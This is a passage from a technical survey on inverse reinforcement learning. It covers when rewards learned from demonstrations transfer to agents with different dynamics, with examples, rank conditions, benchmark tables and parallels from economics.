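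The condition fails for a robot on a chequered floor that has to move one square up, down, left or right at every step. Each move takes it to a square of the other colour, so no white square is linked to a black one. With a discount of 0.9, the learned reward could be the true one plus 9 on every white square and minus 10 on every black square. The changes cancel over each white square and the black square that follows it, since 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the source robot behaves as before. A new robot that can stand still would stay on a white square and collect 9 extra points per step. If the source robot had been able to stand still, the condition would have held and the false reward would not have fitted its behaviour.

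Even when these methods work, they recover the reward only up to an added constant, which matters in tasks that can end early. A positive constant rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, while a negative one rewards it for ending the episode quickly, perhaps by falling over. Arnob (2020), in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, points out that many implementations implicitly assign zero reward to everything after the episode ends, which biases learning. Arnob's method also learns a reward for the final state.

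Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward which is safe under all dynamics must be state-only. This holds for rewards that depend only on the state and action, because in a body where every action has the same effect, any difference in reward between actions would change the agent's behaviour for no good reason. But their theorem also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is too strong for these, because the shaping bonus of Ng and colleagues is one such reward and is safe under all dynamics.

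### The moved wall and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues started with random worlds of 16 states and 4 actions, where the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant and the state-action version learned a shaped reward. They then ran two transfer tests in a physics simulator. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal. It has to pass a wall on the left in the demonstrations, but the wall is moved for the test so that it has to pass on the right. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run forwards, and the test ant's two front legs are shrunk and disabled. Arnob explains that the disabled joints are about 150 times harder to move.

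The comparisons included GAN-GCL, an adversarial method that evaluates whole trajectories instead of single steps, and GAIL, which copies the demonstrator's policy without recovering a reward. Training on the true reward gives a rough idea of the achievable score. Scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better.

| Method | Maze with moved wall | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
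| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, the state-only reward was almost as good as the true one, while the state-action reward sent the agent along its old path, into the wall. The ant result is weaker than people sometimes suggest, because the state-only reward scored only about 41% of what the true reward achieved. It did produce a new gait, in which the ant turns to face forwards and crawls on its hind legs, and no other learned method moved the ant forwards at all. The GAN-GCL results also show that a state-only reward doesn't help if the method can't learn the original task, which GAN-GCL mostly couldn't.

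Restricting the reward to states lowers performance in the source body. In plain imitation on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, AIRL scored 891.9 with a state-only reward and 1,839.8 with a state-action reward, while the expert scored 1,811.2. The drop was much smaller on the other three tasks.

### When actions have costs

People often care about effort, energy use or wear, which depend on the agent's actions as well as the states it reaches. If the true reward penalizes them, a state-only model can only represent those penalties as properties of states.

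Suppose that pressing *a* in the button world carries an effort penalty of 1 point, while reaching Y gives a reward of only 0.9. The demonstrator in body 1 then slightly prefers *b* and presses *a* about 47.5% of the time. A state-only reward can fit this behaviour exactly by assigning −0.11 to Y. In body 2, button *b* leads to Y without a penalty, so an agent with the true reward would press it forever, for a true value of 9. An agent with the learned reward avoids Y by pressing *a* at every step, for a true value of −10. A state-action reward could at least have represented the true reward.

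Designers can sometimes fix this by adding variables to the state, such as battery level, which reflects energy use, but they have to know in advance which variables matter.

### When outcomes depend on chance

The theorem's proof has a gap when actions have uncertain outcomes. The shaping bonus depends on the average potential of the next state, so this average must be the same for every action. Fu and colleagues conclude that every possible next state has the same potential, which follows only if each action has a single outcome.

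Kim and colleagues give an extreme example in which every action is equally likely to lead to every state. All the states are linked, so the dynamics are decomposable, but behaviour in this world reveals nothing about the reward.

Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give another example with three states. The agent never leaves either end state, and from the middle it moves to each of the three with probability one third. The middle state links them all, but potentials of 1, 2 and 3 still pass the averaging test, because the average of the three is 2. They propose a different condition:

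$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$$

$P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the best policy, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $|S|$ is the number of states. The condition means that if a potential equals its average value one step later in every state, it must be constant.

Nobody knows $P$ for a real robot. In a follow-up, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) ask how often the condition would hold if $P$ were random. They draw each row uniformly from all probability distributions and let the number of states grow. They prove that exactly one singular value of $P - I$ is zero and that the rest cluster around 1, so the condition holds with high probability. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states agree with the proof. The result still holds with a few obstacles, which they represent as zeros in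 a few rows, but wide barriers move the singular values away from 1. They conclude that AIRL's framework is sound and that its failures come from the learning algorithm it uses.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the rank condition does not guarantee that the reward can be recovered. $P$ averages over the agent's actions, so it cannot be used to determine whether different actions have different effects. Kim and colleagues' world passes the rank test easily. The proof assumes its conclusion by setting the error in the learned reward to zero when solving for the potential. The condition isn't necessary either. In a corridor where the agent can stand still, or walk to either end and stay there, a state-only reward is recoverable, but the two end states make the rank too low to meet the condition.

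The shaping formula implies a test that does work. Dynamics pass if the only potentials whose average next value is the same for all actions, in every state, are constants. Random dynamics would usually pass this test too, provided that each action gets its own random outcomes. But a random matrix lets the agent jump from any state to any other. The analysis doesn't cover the matrix for a real body, where nearly every entry would be zero because the body can only reach nearby states.

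The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues compared two algorithms for training the policy inside AIRL. PPO learns only from the current policy's own steps, while SAC reuses old data and adds a bonus for randomising its actions. They tested transfer to three altered mazes and two altered ants, one with legs twice as long. In all five tests, rewards learned with PPO and then optimised with SAC in the altered maze or ant gave results close to training on the true reward. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, even though SAC had imitated the demonstrator better and faster in the original setting, so good imitation does not show that a reward will transfer.

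The reason for the difference is less clear. Zhang and Zhou first attributed it to SAC's entropy bonus. They show that the bonus makes the learned reward depend partly on the policy if the demonstrator maximises reward alone, but their own demonstrator was trained with SAC, and so with the bonus. The follow-up attributes the difference to the noisier updates that come from reusing old data. Arnob, who had also used SAC within AIRL, reported that the learned reward could be used to retrain policies on the original maze and ant tasks.

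### A reward that depends on its training partner

A discriminator only has to separate the demonstrator's behaviour from the current policy's, so as the policy improves, the discriminator may lose the ability to recognise bad behaviour. Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, tested this on the half-cheetah. They saved GAIL's discriminator every five rounds and used the saved copies to score behaviour from every stage of another agent's training. The copies saved in later rounds gave higher rewards to clumsy behaviour than to skilled behaviour.

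This is a serious problem for transfer, since an agent in a new body usually starts out clumsy. The identification theorems don't cover it because they assume the learned reward is accurate everywhere.

Luo and colleagues' method, DARL, averages the rewards from about 100 discriminators saved throughout training, with the early ones able to guide a beginner and the late ones an expert.

### Letting the reward see actions again

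DARL also drops the state-only restriction, which Luo and colleagues consider too strict. Qureshi, Boots and Yip had tried this earlier in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They used a reward that depends on both state and action, and tied the shaping potential to "empowerment", roughly how much the agent's actions can influence what happens next. But fixing the potential doesn't stop the reward term from including shaping of its own, as "0.9 for pressing *a*" does.

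DARL instead limits the information that reaches the discriminator. One network encodes the state and another encodes the action, and the discriminator receives only the two codes. Training penalises mutual information between the codes and the next state, which measures how much the codes help to predict that state. A shaping term depends on which state an action leads to, so a discriminator without that information can't learn one.

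Luo and colleagues tested four simulated walkers and runners under 20 randomly drawn strengths of gravity, from about half to almost twice the Earth's. They measured how often the learned and true rewards agreed on whether an update had improved the policy. DARL's reward agreed with the true reward 91–94% of the time, depending on the robot, while state-only AIRL's agreed 29–61% of the time, which is roughly chance. AIRL's poor result is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' diagnosis, since Luo and colleagues used PPO throughout. Part of DARL's lead must come from the averaging, because the AIRL baselines used only their final discriminator. Without the penalty, the half-cheetah still learned under normal gravity but learned nothing when gravity changed.

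There is no proof that the penalty removes shaping and keeps the true reward. In the button world, it would correctly push the encoder to hide the button and keep the state. But if the true reward also depended on the effort of pressing the button, the penalty would wrongly hide that too. Position and speed, which most rewards need, also help to predict the next state, so the penalty has to be weak enough for the encoder to keep them. Luo and colleagues found that results were sensitive to the penalty's strength, and tuning it for a new body requires a way to tell good behaviour from bad in that body.

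### Hiding the body inside the state

A state-only reward can still be tied to a body, because the state usually describes the body. The ant's state contains the angles of its legs, and a reward learned from a healthy ant may favour leg positions that an injured ant can't reach. Gui and Doshi (2025), in *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, note that the torso moves in much the same way whichever legs are disabled. They designed their method, TraIRL, to find such shared features automatically.

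The method needs demonstrations from at least two source tasks. A single encoder compresses states from all of them into a short code, and a separate decoder for each task reconstructs the original states. A discriminator compares the codes of expert and learner, and the reward depends only on the code. In the tests below, the half-cheetah and ant rewards were learned from pairs of robots with different legs disabled than in the target robot. The robot arm's reward was learned from demonstrations of feeding a person who sat still and a person with tremors. Of the three earlier methods tested, I2L performed best on every target.

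| Target task | TraIRL | I2L | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, no legs disabled | 5,835 | 4,513 | 6,420 |
| Ant, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,918 | 2,585 | 3,369 |
| Ant, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 3,157 | 2,618 | 3,591 |
| Robot arm scratching an itch | −3.82 | −10.07 | −1.18 |

TraIRL was no better than I2L on two of the four half-cheetah and ant source tasks, so better imitation doesn't fully explain its advantage on the targets. In a test labelled one-shot, a half-cheetah trained with a reward learned from ants scored 5,379, which is 84% of the expert's score. The itch result is less impressive than it looks, because all the methods received a hand-written bonus for reaching the goal.

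Gui and Doshi prove that a reward transfers if two distances are small: the distance between the expert's codes in the source and target tasks, and the distance between the expert's codes and those of a policy trained on the learned reward in the source task. Measuring the first distance requires an expert in the target body, which the method is supposed to make unnecessary. Their definition of transfer is also weaker than the one based on lost value, because it compares the source policy with the target's best policy and does not limit how badly an agent might do when it maximises the reward in the target body.

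The successor, *ConTraIRL* (Gui, Doshi and Banerjee, 2026), gives each state two codes, one for the dynamics and one for the goal. It is meant for new combinations of familiar bodies and goals. For example, the demonstrations might show a healthy robot walking and running and an injured robot walking, and the target would be an injured robot running. Training pulls together the dynamics codes of expert states that share a body and a phase of the task, whatever the goal, and pushes other pairs apart. It does the same for goal codes across bodies. A state's reward is high when its dynamics code resembles the average expert code for the target's body and its goal code resembles the average expert code for the target's goal.

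Gui and colleagues report that their method had the highest returns of those compared on all four simulated benchmarks, and better returns and success rates on assistive-robot tasks. But it requires more supervision than the others, because the environment has to label the dynamics, the goal and the current phase, such as standing, walking or running, and someone has to supply a few expert states from the target task. The guarantee for new combinations assumes that the codes separate body from goal perfectly, and that some policy can match the experts for both at once. The second assumption may fail if an injured robot needs a way of running that neither the healthy runner nor the injured walker showed.

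## Learning one reward from several agents with different dynamics

A reward model with fewer inputs can represent fewer goals. An alternative is to leave the reward unrestricted and record two agents that share a goal but have different bodies. In the example with two buttons, the behaviour of body 1 fits both the true reward, "1 in Y", and the false one, "0.9 for pressing *a*". In body 2, where the buttons are swapped, a demonstrator would press *b* about 71% of the time under the true reward but only about 29% under the false one, so a few dozen presses are enough to reject the false reward.

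### What two bodies leave undetermined

Other false rewards might still fit both bodies. Each body has a set of shaping terms that can't be detected from its behavior, and the ambiguity that remains after observing both bodies is the intersection of the two sets.

In the button example, suppose a shaping term gives Y a potential $d$ higher than X's. In body 1, the term adds 0.9$d$ to the reward for pressing *a* rather than *b*, because *a* leads to Y. It also makes a press in Y worth $d$ less than the same press in X. In body 2, a term that makes presses in Y worth $d$ less has to add the 0.9$d$ to *b* instead, because *b* leads to Y there. The same term can't do both unless $d$ is zero. The potential is then constant, so the reward is determined except for a constant added to every reward.

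Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that two demonstrators are enough whenever their environments differ sufficiently. The argument uses the formula that expresses a noisy demonstrator's reward through its action probabilities and its values $V$. Both demonstrators have the same reward, so the two versions of the formula must agree for every state and action:

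$$\log \pi_0(a \mid s) + V_0(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[V_0(s')] = \log \pi_1(a \mid s) + V_1(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[V_1(s')]$$

An observer with unlimited recordings knows everything here except $V_0$ and $V_1$, which contain one unknown number per state for each demonstrator. With $|S|$ states, that makes $2|S|$ unknowns in a set of linear equations. Cao and colleagues stated the condition for solving them in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an equivalent condition that a computer can check. The two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant if and only if

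$$\operatorname{rank}\,\big[\,E - \gamma P_0,\;\; E - \gamma P_1\,\big] = 2|S| - 1$$

Each row of these matrices stands for one action in one state. $P_0$ and $P_1$ list the probabilities of the next state, and $E$ has a 1 in the column of the current state. The rank, which is the number of linearly independent columns, is always less than $2|S|$ because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour.

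For the two buttons, with rows for *a* in X, *b* in X, *a* in Y and *b* in Y, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 & 0.1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 1 & -0.9 \\ 0 & 0.1 & -0.9 & 1 \\ -0.9 & 1 & 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two columns add up to 0.1 in every row, and so do the last two. This is the only linear dependency among the four columns, so the rank is 3, as the condition requires for two states. If both agents had body 1, the rank would be only 2.

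For most pairs of bodies, observing both agents is enough to identify their shared reward up to a constant. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, note that with two generic transition laws, adding a constant is the only change to the reward that is undetectable under both.

Two demonstrators with the same body can also be enough if one is more patient than the other. Rolland and colleagues show that this works under the same condition that lets us identify a state-only reward from a single demonstrator. The chequered floor doesn't meet this condition, so demonstrators on that floor can't reveal how much a white square is worth, however patient they are.

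For a similar reason, adding demonstrators doesn't always help. Suppose part of the state, such as the weather, evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can then determine the reward up to a constant. For example, a robot that earns five extra points on rainy days behaves exactly like one that doesn't. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the target agent can't change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore also look for a weaker guarantee, that any reward that fits two demonstrators gives the best policy in a third environment. This only requires that every shaping term that leaves behavior unchanged in both of the first two environments also leaves it unchanged in the third.

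### A reversed reward that nearly fits

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the demonstrators' action probabilities exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example in which a tiny error in those probabilities leads the observer to infer the opposite of the true reward.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The true reward is 1 for each step in state 1. The first demonstrator's next state is 0 with probability 75%, whatever action it takes. The second demonstrator's next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $\beta$. The pair passes the rank test for any $\beta$ above zero.

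The reversed reward is −1 for each step in state 1. The first demonstrator chooses at random under either reward, since its actions change nothing. If $\beta$ is 0.01, the second demonstrator chooses action 0 in state 0 with probability 0.498 under the true reward and 0.502 under the reversed one. An observer would need roughly 200,000 of its recorded choices in that state to tell the two rewards apart reliably.

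In a new environment, action 0 keeps the agent in state 0, while action 1 takes it to state 1 for good. An agent with the reversed reward chooses to stay in state 0 about 96% of the time. If it starts there, it achieves a true value of 5.9 instead of 15.5, counting the bonus for randomising. Averaged over both starting states, the loss is about 4.81. (The paper's formula for the new environment names the wrong state, but its figure of 4.81 matches the version described here.)

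The rank test doesn't reveal this problem because it gives only a yes or a no. It is also unreliable when the dynamics are estimated. Rolland and colleagues warn that small errors in the matrices can change the rank, so two identical robots might pass merely because their dynamics were estimated separately. They give an alternative condition for estimated dynamics.

Liu and Lin point out that an effect can be identified without being measured precisely. They study how firms respond to rivals, using variation in the rivals' behaviour as well as in the dynamics. In data on US airline routes served by both Southwest and American, Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so there is little evidence of what American does when Southwest is absent. Some of the rival's effects on payoffs still passed the rank test, but even for the best-measured of these, the margin of uncertainty was about six times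 as wide as the whole range of observed behaviour. Liu and Lin calculate that narrowing it to that range would take about 35 times as much information.

### Measuring how different two bodies are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with a set of angles. The shaping terms that can't be detected from one body's behavior form a line, plane, or higher-dimensional flat surface through the origin in the space of all rewards. Principal angles measure the tilt between two such surfaces. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one surface and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. The first angle between two bodies is always zero because both surfaces contain the constant rewards. The second is zero exactly when the surfaces also share rewards other than the constants, which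 is when the rank condition fails.

When the second angle, $\theta_2$, is small, a learned reward can nearly fit both demonstrators and still be far from the true reward. Similarly, someone can be within ten metres of two nearly parallel roads and still be a long way from where they cross, whereas if the roads met at a right angle, that person would have to be close to the crossing. If the learned reward's distance from the rewards that fit each demonstrator is at most $\delta$, its distance from the true reward is at most $\delta / \sin(\theta_2/2)$, ignoring constants.

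For the two buttons, $\theta_2$ is about 84°, so errors grow by at most a factor of 1.5. In the example with the reversed reward and $\beta = 0.01$, $\theta_2$ is about 0.4°, and errors can grow more than 300-fold.

This leads to a theorem about transfer to any dynamics. Suppose each demonstrator's behaviour is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of the best possible value under the learned reward. The loss from using that reward with any dynamics, for the same states and actions, is then at most

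$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

Here $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the task and on the demonstrators' bonus for randomising. The formula is more useful for comparing pairs of demonstrators than for predicting a loss, because the constants can make the bound enormous. With a discount of 0.9, two actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and the standard bonus, two of the factors alone multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that these worst-case constants are large and leave open whether better ones exist. The bound also gets worse as demonstrators become less noisy, and the researchers expect similar guarantees to be hard to obtain for perfect demonstrators unless the class of rewards is restricted.

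Their other theorem covers a single demonstrator and a target with similar dynamics. In this case a large angle is bad, because the target should hide nearly the same shaping terms as the source. With unlimited data, the bound on the loss falls to

$$\frac{2 D^2 \sin^2 \theta_{\max}}{\eta}$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between source and target and $D$ is the largest distance between any two candidate rewards. More recordings of the same body can't lower it any further. The theorem doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's, which has no limit like $D$ on the size of rewards.

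Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested the two-demonstrator theorem on a grid where wind could push the agent one cell further. One demonstrator faced a north wind and the other an east wind. They varied the chance of a push from 1% to 100% and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. More frequent pushes made the two demonstrators' dynamics more different, which increased the second angle. As predicted, the learned rewards then transferred better, both to a grid with a south wind and to a windless grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction than before.

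### Choosing which dynamics to observe

Changing the dynamics can be easier than collecting more demonstrations. A robotics laboratory can alter the weight or friction of an object in minutes, but it needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) therefore ask which dynamics the demonstrator should face next.

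The method starts with a warm-up in which the demonstrator acts under each of the available dynamics in turn, which gives a first estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much the demonstrator's behaviour would change, under each of the dynamics, if the reward changed slightly in each direction. Directions that wouldn't change the behaviour correspond to shaping terms or to rewards in states the agent can't reach. The method tracks the evidence about each direction and chooses the dynamics that would add the most evidence about directions where it is scarce. After each new demonstration, it updates the reward and chooses again.

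Villin and colleagues prove that, after a long enough warm-up, the loss under any target dynamics $P$ has a bound in two parts. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, it is

$$\text{loss}(P) \lesssim \frac{d_\star\, d_U}{N} + g_\perp(P)\, B^2$$

The first part shrinks as the number of demonstrations $N$ grows. $d_U$ is the number of independent reward directions that the available dynamics can reveal, and $d_\star$ is a similar count that also reflects noise in the demonstrations. The number of available dynamics affects only how long the warm-up lasts.

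The second part doesn't shrink with more demonstrations. $B$ is a cap on the size of the reward's weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best behaviour under $P$ depends on directions that none of the available dynamics reveal. For example, if demonstrations from the available robots can't reveal what a white square is worth, a target robot that can stand on one may lose a lot of reward, and only observing a different kind of robot can fix this. The second part is zero if the target is one of the available dynamics.

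In one experiment, Villin and colleagues had each method collect 100 demonstrations from ten randomly generated dynamics with 20 states and 5 actions, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new dynamics. In one version, the ten dynamics were all very different from each other, while in the other, some were alike and some were unlike all the rest. The table gives the worst loss multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

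| Method | All ten very different | Some alike, some isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without a warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| An earlier method that designs environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each of the ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward learned from one of the ten | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy copied from one of the ten | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Most of the gain in the first version comes from using several dynamics, since cycling through them worked nearly as well as choosing among them. Choosing matters more in the second version, where cycling wastes demonstrations on nearly identical dynamics. The last two rows count against the original argument that rewards transfer better than policies, because on this worst-case measure a reward learned from one environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's policy.

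Villin and colleagues also used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of different value. Without a warm-up, active choice did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking turns did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are informative because a demonstrator who can't reach a goal wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary cell is worth more than another.

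The warm-up made results slightly worse in both columns of the table and in the mazes, although the proof depends on it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active choice may cover the neglected directions from the start, without the warm-up.

### Learning for one known target

Sometimes people know the target environment in advance. For example, they may have recordings of expert drivers on a closed test track and want a policy for city streets. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies this case when data from both environments are limited. The target data show what happened after each action, but they include no rewards and need not come from an expert.

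A reward learned from limited data never fits the source's equations perfectly. If that reward is then used to plan in the target, the planner treats the leftover error as part of the true reward. Hao and colleagues instead solve the equations for source and target together. They prove that small leftover errors then have no first-order effect on the target's estimated values, so shrinking the errors tenfold reduces their effect about a hundredfold. Errors in the estimated source dynamics still carry over to the target.

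They compared the two approaches in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 treatment options, using 2,500 expert episodes from the source and 25,000 ordinary episodes from the target. In the setting with the least random target policy, solving the equations together cut the average squared error in the target's state values, which estimate how well patients will do, from 83.4 to 6.7. But it only slightly improved the resulting treatment decisions, reducing their loss from 0.171 to 0.168.

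Hao and colleagues remove the ambiguity between rewards by assuming a value for the reward of one action, here "no treatment". If that assumption is wrong, neither approach can correct it.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the reward

Economists face the same problem when they predict how firms or households will respond to a new policy. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that models fitted to past behaviour are unreliable for this, because people change their decision rules when the policy changes. Economists therefore try to estimate the payoffs behind the decisions.

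The economists' standard tool, the dynamic discrete choice model, resembles the noisy demonstrator model. A firm chooses among a few actions to maximise its discounted payoffs, and private random shocks to those payoffs explain why it doesn't always choose the same action in the same state. With the most common kind of shock, the choice probabilities follow the same formula as the entropy-regularised demonstrator's. Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002) proved that such choices don't determine the payoffs, as Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan (2021) recount in their survey *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*. Economists usually deal with this by setting the payoff of one action to zero in every state. This is harmless for one-off choices, but when choices affect future states, the firm's response to new transition probabilities depends on the payoffs set to zero.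 If those payoffs aren't actually zero, the predicted response is biased.

Economists can predict behaviour without knowing the payoffs if every set of payoffs that fits the data leads to the same prediction. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out when this happens. Behaviour is predictable if a policy adds a known amount to payoffs, such as a fixed subsidy, because the dynamics stay the same and so the hidden terms still don't affect behaviour. It is also predictable if a policy removes an option without changing the possible states. It usually isn't predictable if a policy changes payoffs by a percentage, because the percentage applies to the hidden terms too.

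Changing the transition probabilities generally makes behaviour unpredictable as well. Let $F_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$, and $F_J$ the matrix for any reference action $J$. The data determine behaviour under the new probabilities if and only if, for every action $a$, the matrix

$$(I - \gamma F_a)(I - \gamma F_J)^{-1}$$

is the same before and after the change. This happens exactly when the old and new dynamics hide the same shaping terms. In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's terms, the largest principal angle between them is zero.

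Kalouptsidi and colleagues simulate a firm that can enter or leave a market. An economist who assumes that the firm has no fixed costs will overestimate its profits. To explain why the firm doesn't enter more often, the economist must then also overestimate the cost of entry and the money the firm recovers on leaving. The resulting model fits the firm's past behaviour perfectly, but it wrongly predicts that repeatedly entering and leaving will be profitable under a subsidy that pays a percentage of entry costs.

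They found a similar problem in real data on US farmland. One model set some of the costs of switching between crops and other uses to zero, as earlier work had done. The other used the resale price of land as a measure of its future value, which supplies the missing $V$ directly, and the evidence was against the assumption of zero costs. Both models predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns. But they predicted responses in opposite directions to a rise in the cost of replanting crops, which a fertiliser tax might cause.

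Economists can make more predictions if they assume that payoffs follow a simple formula. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that this assumption is enough for most published predictions about changes in transition probabilities, provided the formula is right. A more cautious option is to report a range. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues calculate bounds on outcomes such as average welfare across all payoffs that fit the data and some mild assumptions. A robot designer could similarly calculate the worst loss in the new body over every reward that fits the demonstrations, and collect more data if that loss is too high.

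### What the methods take for granted

The tests of transfer between dynamics used small problems. The wind experiment used a grid, the mazes had 49 cells and the sepsis simulator had 128 states. A robot with a camera has far too many states to list, so nobody could write out its matrix for the rank condition. Villin and colleagues also prove their guarantees only for rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. They suggest extending the method to neural networks by treating the last hidden layer as the features, but haven't tested this.

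Checking the rank condition also requires knowing the dynamics and the discount factor. People can estimate the dynamics from recordings, but they can't determine the discount factor from choices alone. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) reports that economists usually assume a value between 0.9 and 0.99, although studies that estimate it often find lower values. Its method narrows down the value with assumptions about the shape of the payoffs, such as that farmers earn more from a crop when it is more profitable on the market. For one group of Iowa fields, the method put the discount factor between 0.681 and 0.848.

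The most restrictive assumption for robots is that all the agents have the same states, actions and reward. A wheeled robot and a legged one have different joints and motor commands, so someone has to decide which states and actions correspond before the equations can be applied. Even then, the reward may differ if it includes effort. Climbing a step may take a legged robot little effort and a wheeled one a lot, and an observer who assumes that the effort is the same will misinterpret the behavior of one of them.

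## Mistaking a demonstrator's limits for its preferences

An observer who misjudges what a robot can do will get its reward wrong, even if no second agent ever uses that reward. IRL infers what a demonstrator wants by comparing what it did with what else it could have done. An observer who overestimates those options will mistake inability for dislike. For example, if a wheeled robot never visits the upper floor of a house, an algorithm that assumes the robot can climb stairs will conclude that it dislikes the upper floor. Freedman and colleagues studied mistakes about a demonstrator's options in 2020, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that they found some of these mistakes to be catastrophic.

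### A slow demonstrator and a fast robot

Suppose a slow demonstrator can reach a prize worth 6 in two periods or a prize worth 10 in eight. With a discount factor of 0.9 per period, the near prize is worth 0.9² × 6 = 4.86 at the start and the far one 0.9⁸ × 10 = 4.30, so the demonstrator rightly takes the near one.

An observer who knows the demonstrator's speed can conclude only that the near prize is worth at least 0.9⁶, or 0.53, of the far one, which is consistent with the true ratio of 0.6. Another observer wrongly assumes that the demonstrator moves twice as fast and could reach the prizes in one period and four. This observer concludes that the near prize is worth at least 0.9³, or 0.73, of the far one, which rules out the true ratio.

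Now a robot that really is twice as fast uses the second observer's reward. It also takes the near prize, for a true value of 0.9 × 6 = 5.40, when the far prize would have given it 0.9⁴ × 10 = 6.56, so it loses about 18% of the value it could have had. The recording fits ratios on both sides of 0.73, so the first observer would not have known which prize the fast robot should take. That observer could have collected more data, while the second sees no need to.

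More recordings of the same choice don't correct the mistake. A noisy demonstrator with $\beta = 1$ takes the near prize about 64% of the time. If both observers know that the far prize is worth 10, the first observer can infer from this rate that the near prize is worth 6, but the second infers 7.9.

The second observer wrongly assumed that the demonstrator could move as fast as the robot. This mistake is easy to make because engineers usually have a simulator of their own robot but not of the demonstrator. It also defeats the purpose of learning a reward, because a reward that explains the demonstrator's behaviour under the robot's dynamics makes the robot behave like the demonstrator. The robot then copies a policy that suits a slower body.

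### Small errors in the discount or the dynamics

In this example, doubling the assumed speed has the same effect as assuming a discount factor of 0.949 per period instead of 0.9. Observers are likely to get the discount factor wrong, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate prove that IRL cannot tolerate any error in the worst case.

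The STARC distance, which measures the error, runs from 0 to 1 and is usually about 0.5 for two unrelated rewards. If the assumed discount factor differs even slightly from the demonstrator's, the learned reward can be about 0.5 or more from the true one. The same is true if the observer has the wrong dynamics, even for one action in one state. The theorems about transfer assumed a correct model of the source agent. Without one, the learned reward can be wrong even for the demonstrator.

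Shaping is again the reason. Two true rewards that differ by shaping under the demonstrator's discount factor produce the same behaviour, so the observer infers the same reward from both. But the two can rank policies in nearly opposite orders under the discount factor that the observer assumes, so any single inferred reward must be about 0.5 or more away from one of them. Redistribution causes the same problem when the observer assumes the wrong dynamics.

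The conditions on the demonstrator and the environment are the same as in the theorems about transfer. The more important condition is that the true reward could be any function. In the prize example, the observer has to learn only the ratio of two numbers, and a smaller mistake does less harm. If the observer overestimates the demonstrator's speed by 10%, the lower limit on the ratio rises from 0.53 to 0.56, which still allows the true ratio of 0.6. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible rewards could avoid some of the worst cases, but people would have to be sure that the restricted set contains the true reward.

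Their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proved the weaker result that, with either kind of error, the learned reward and the true reward can have different best policies.

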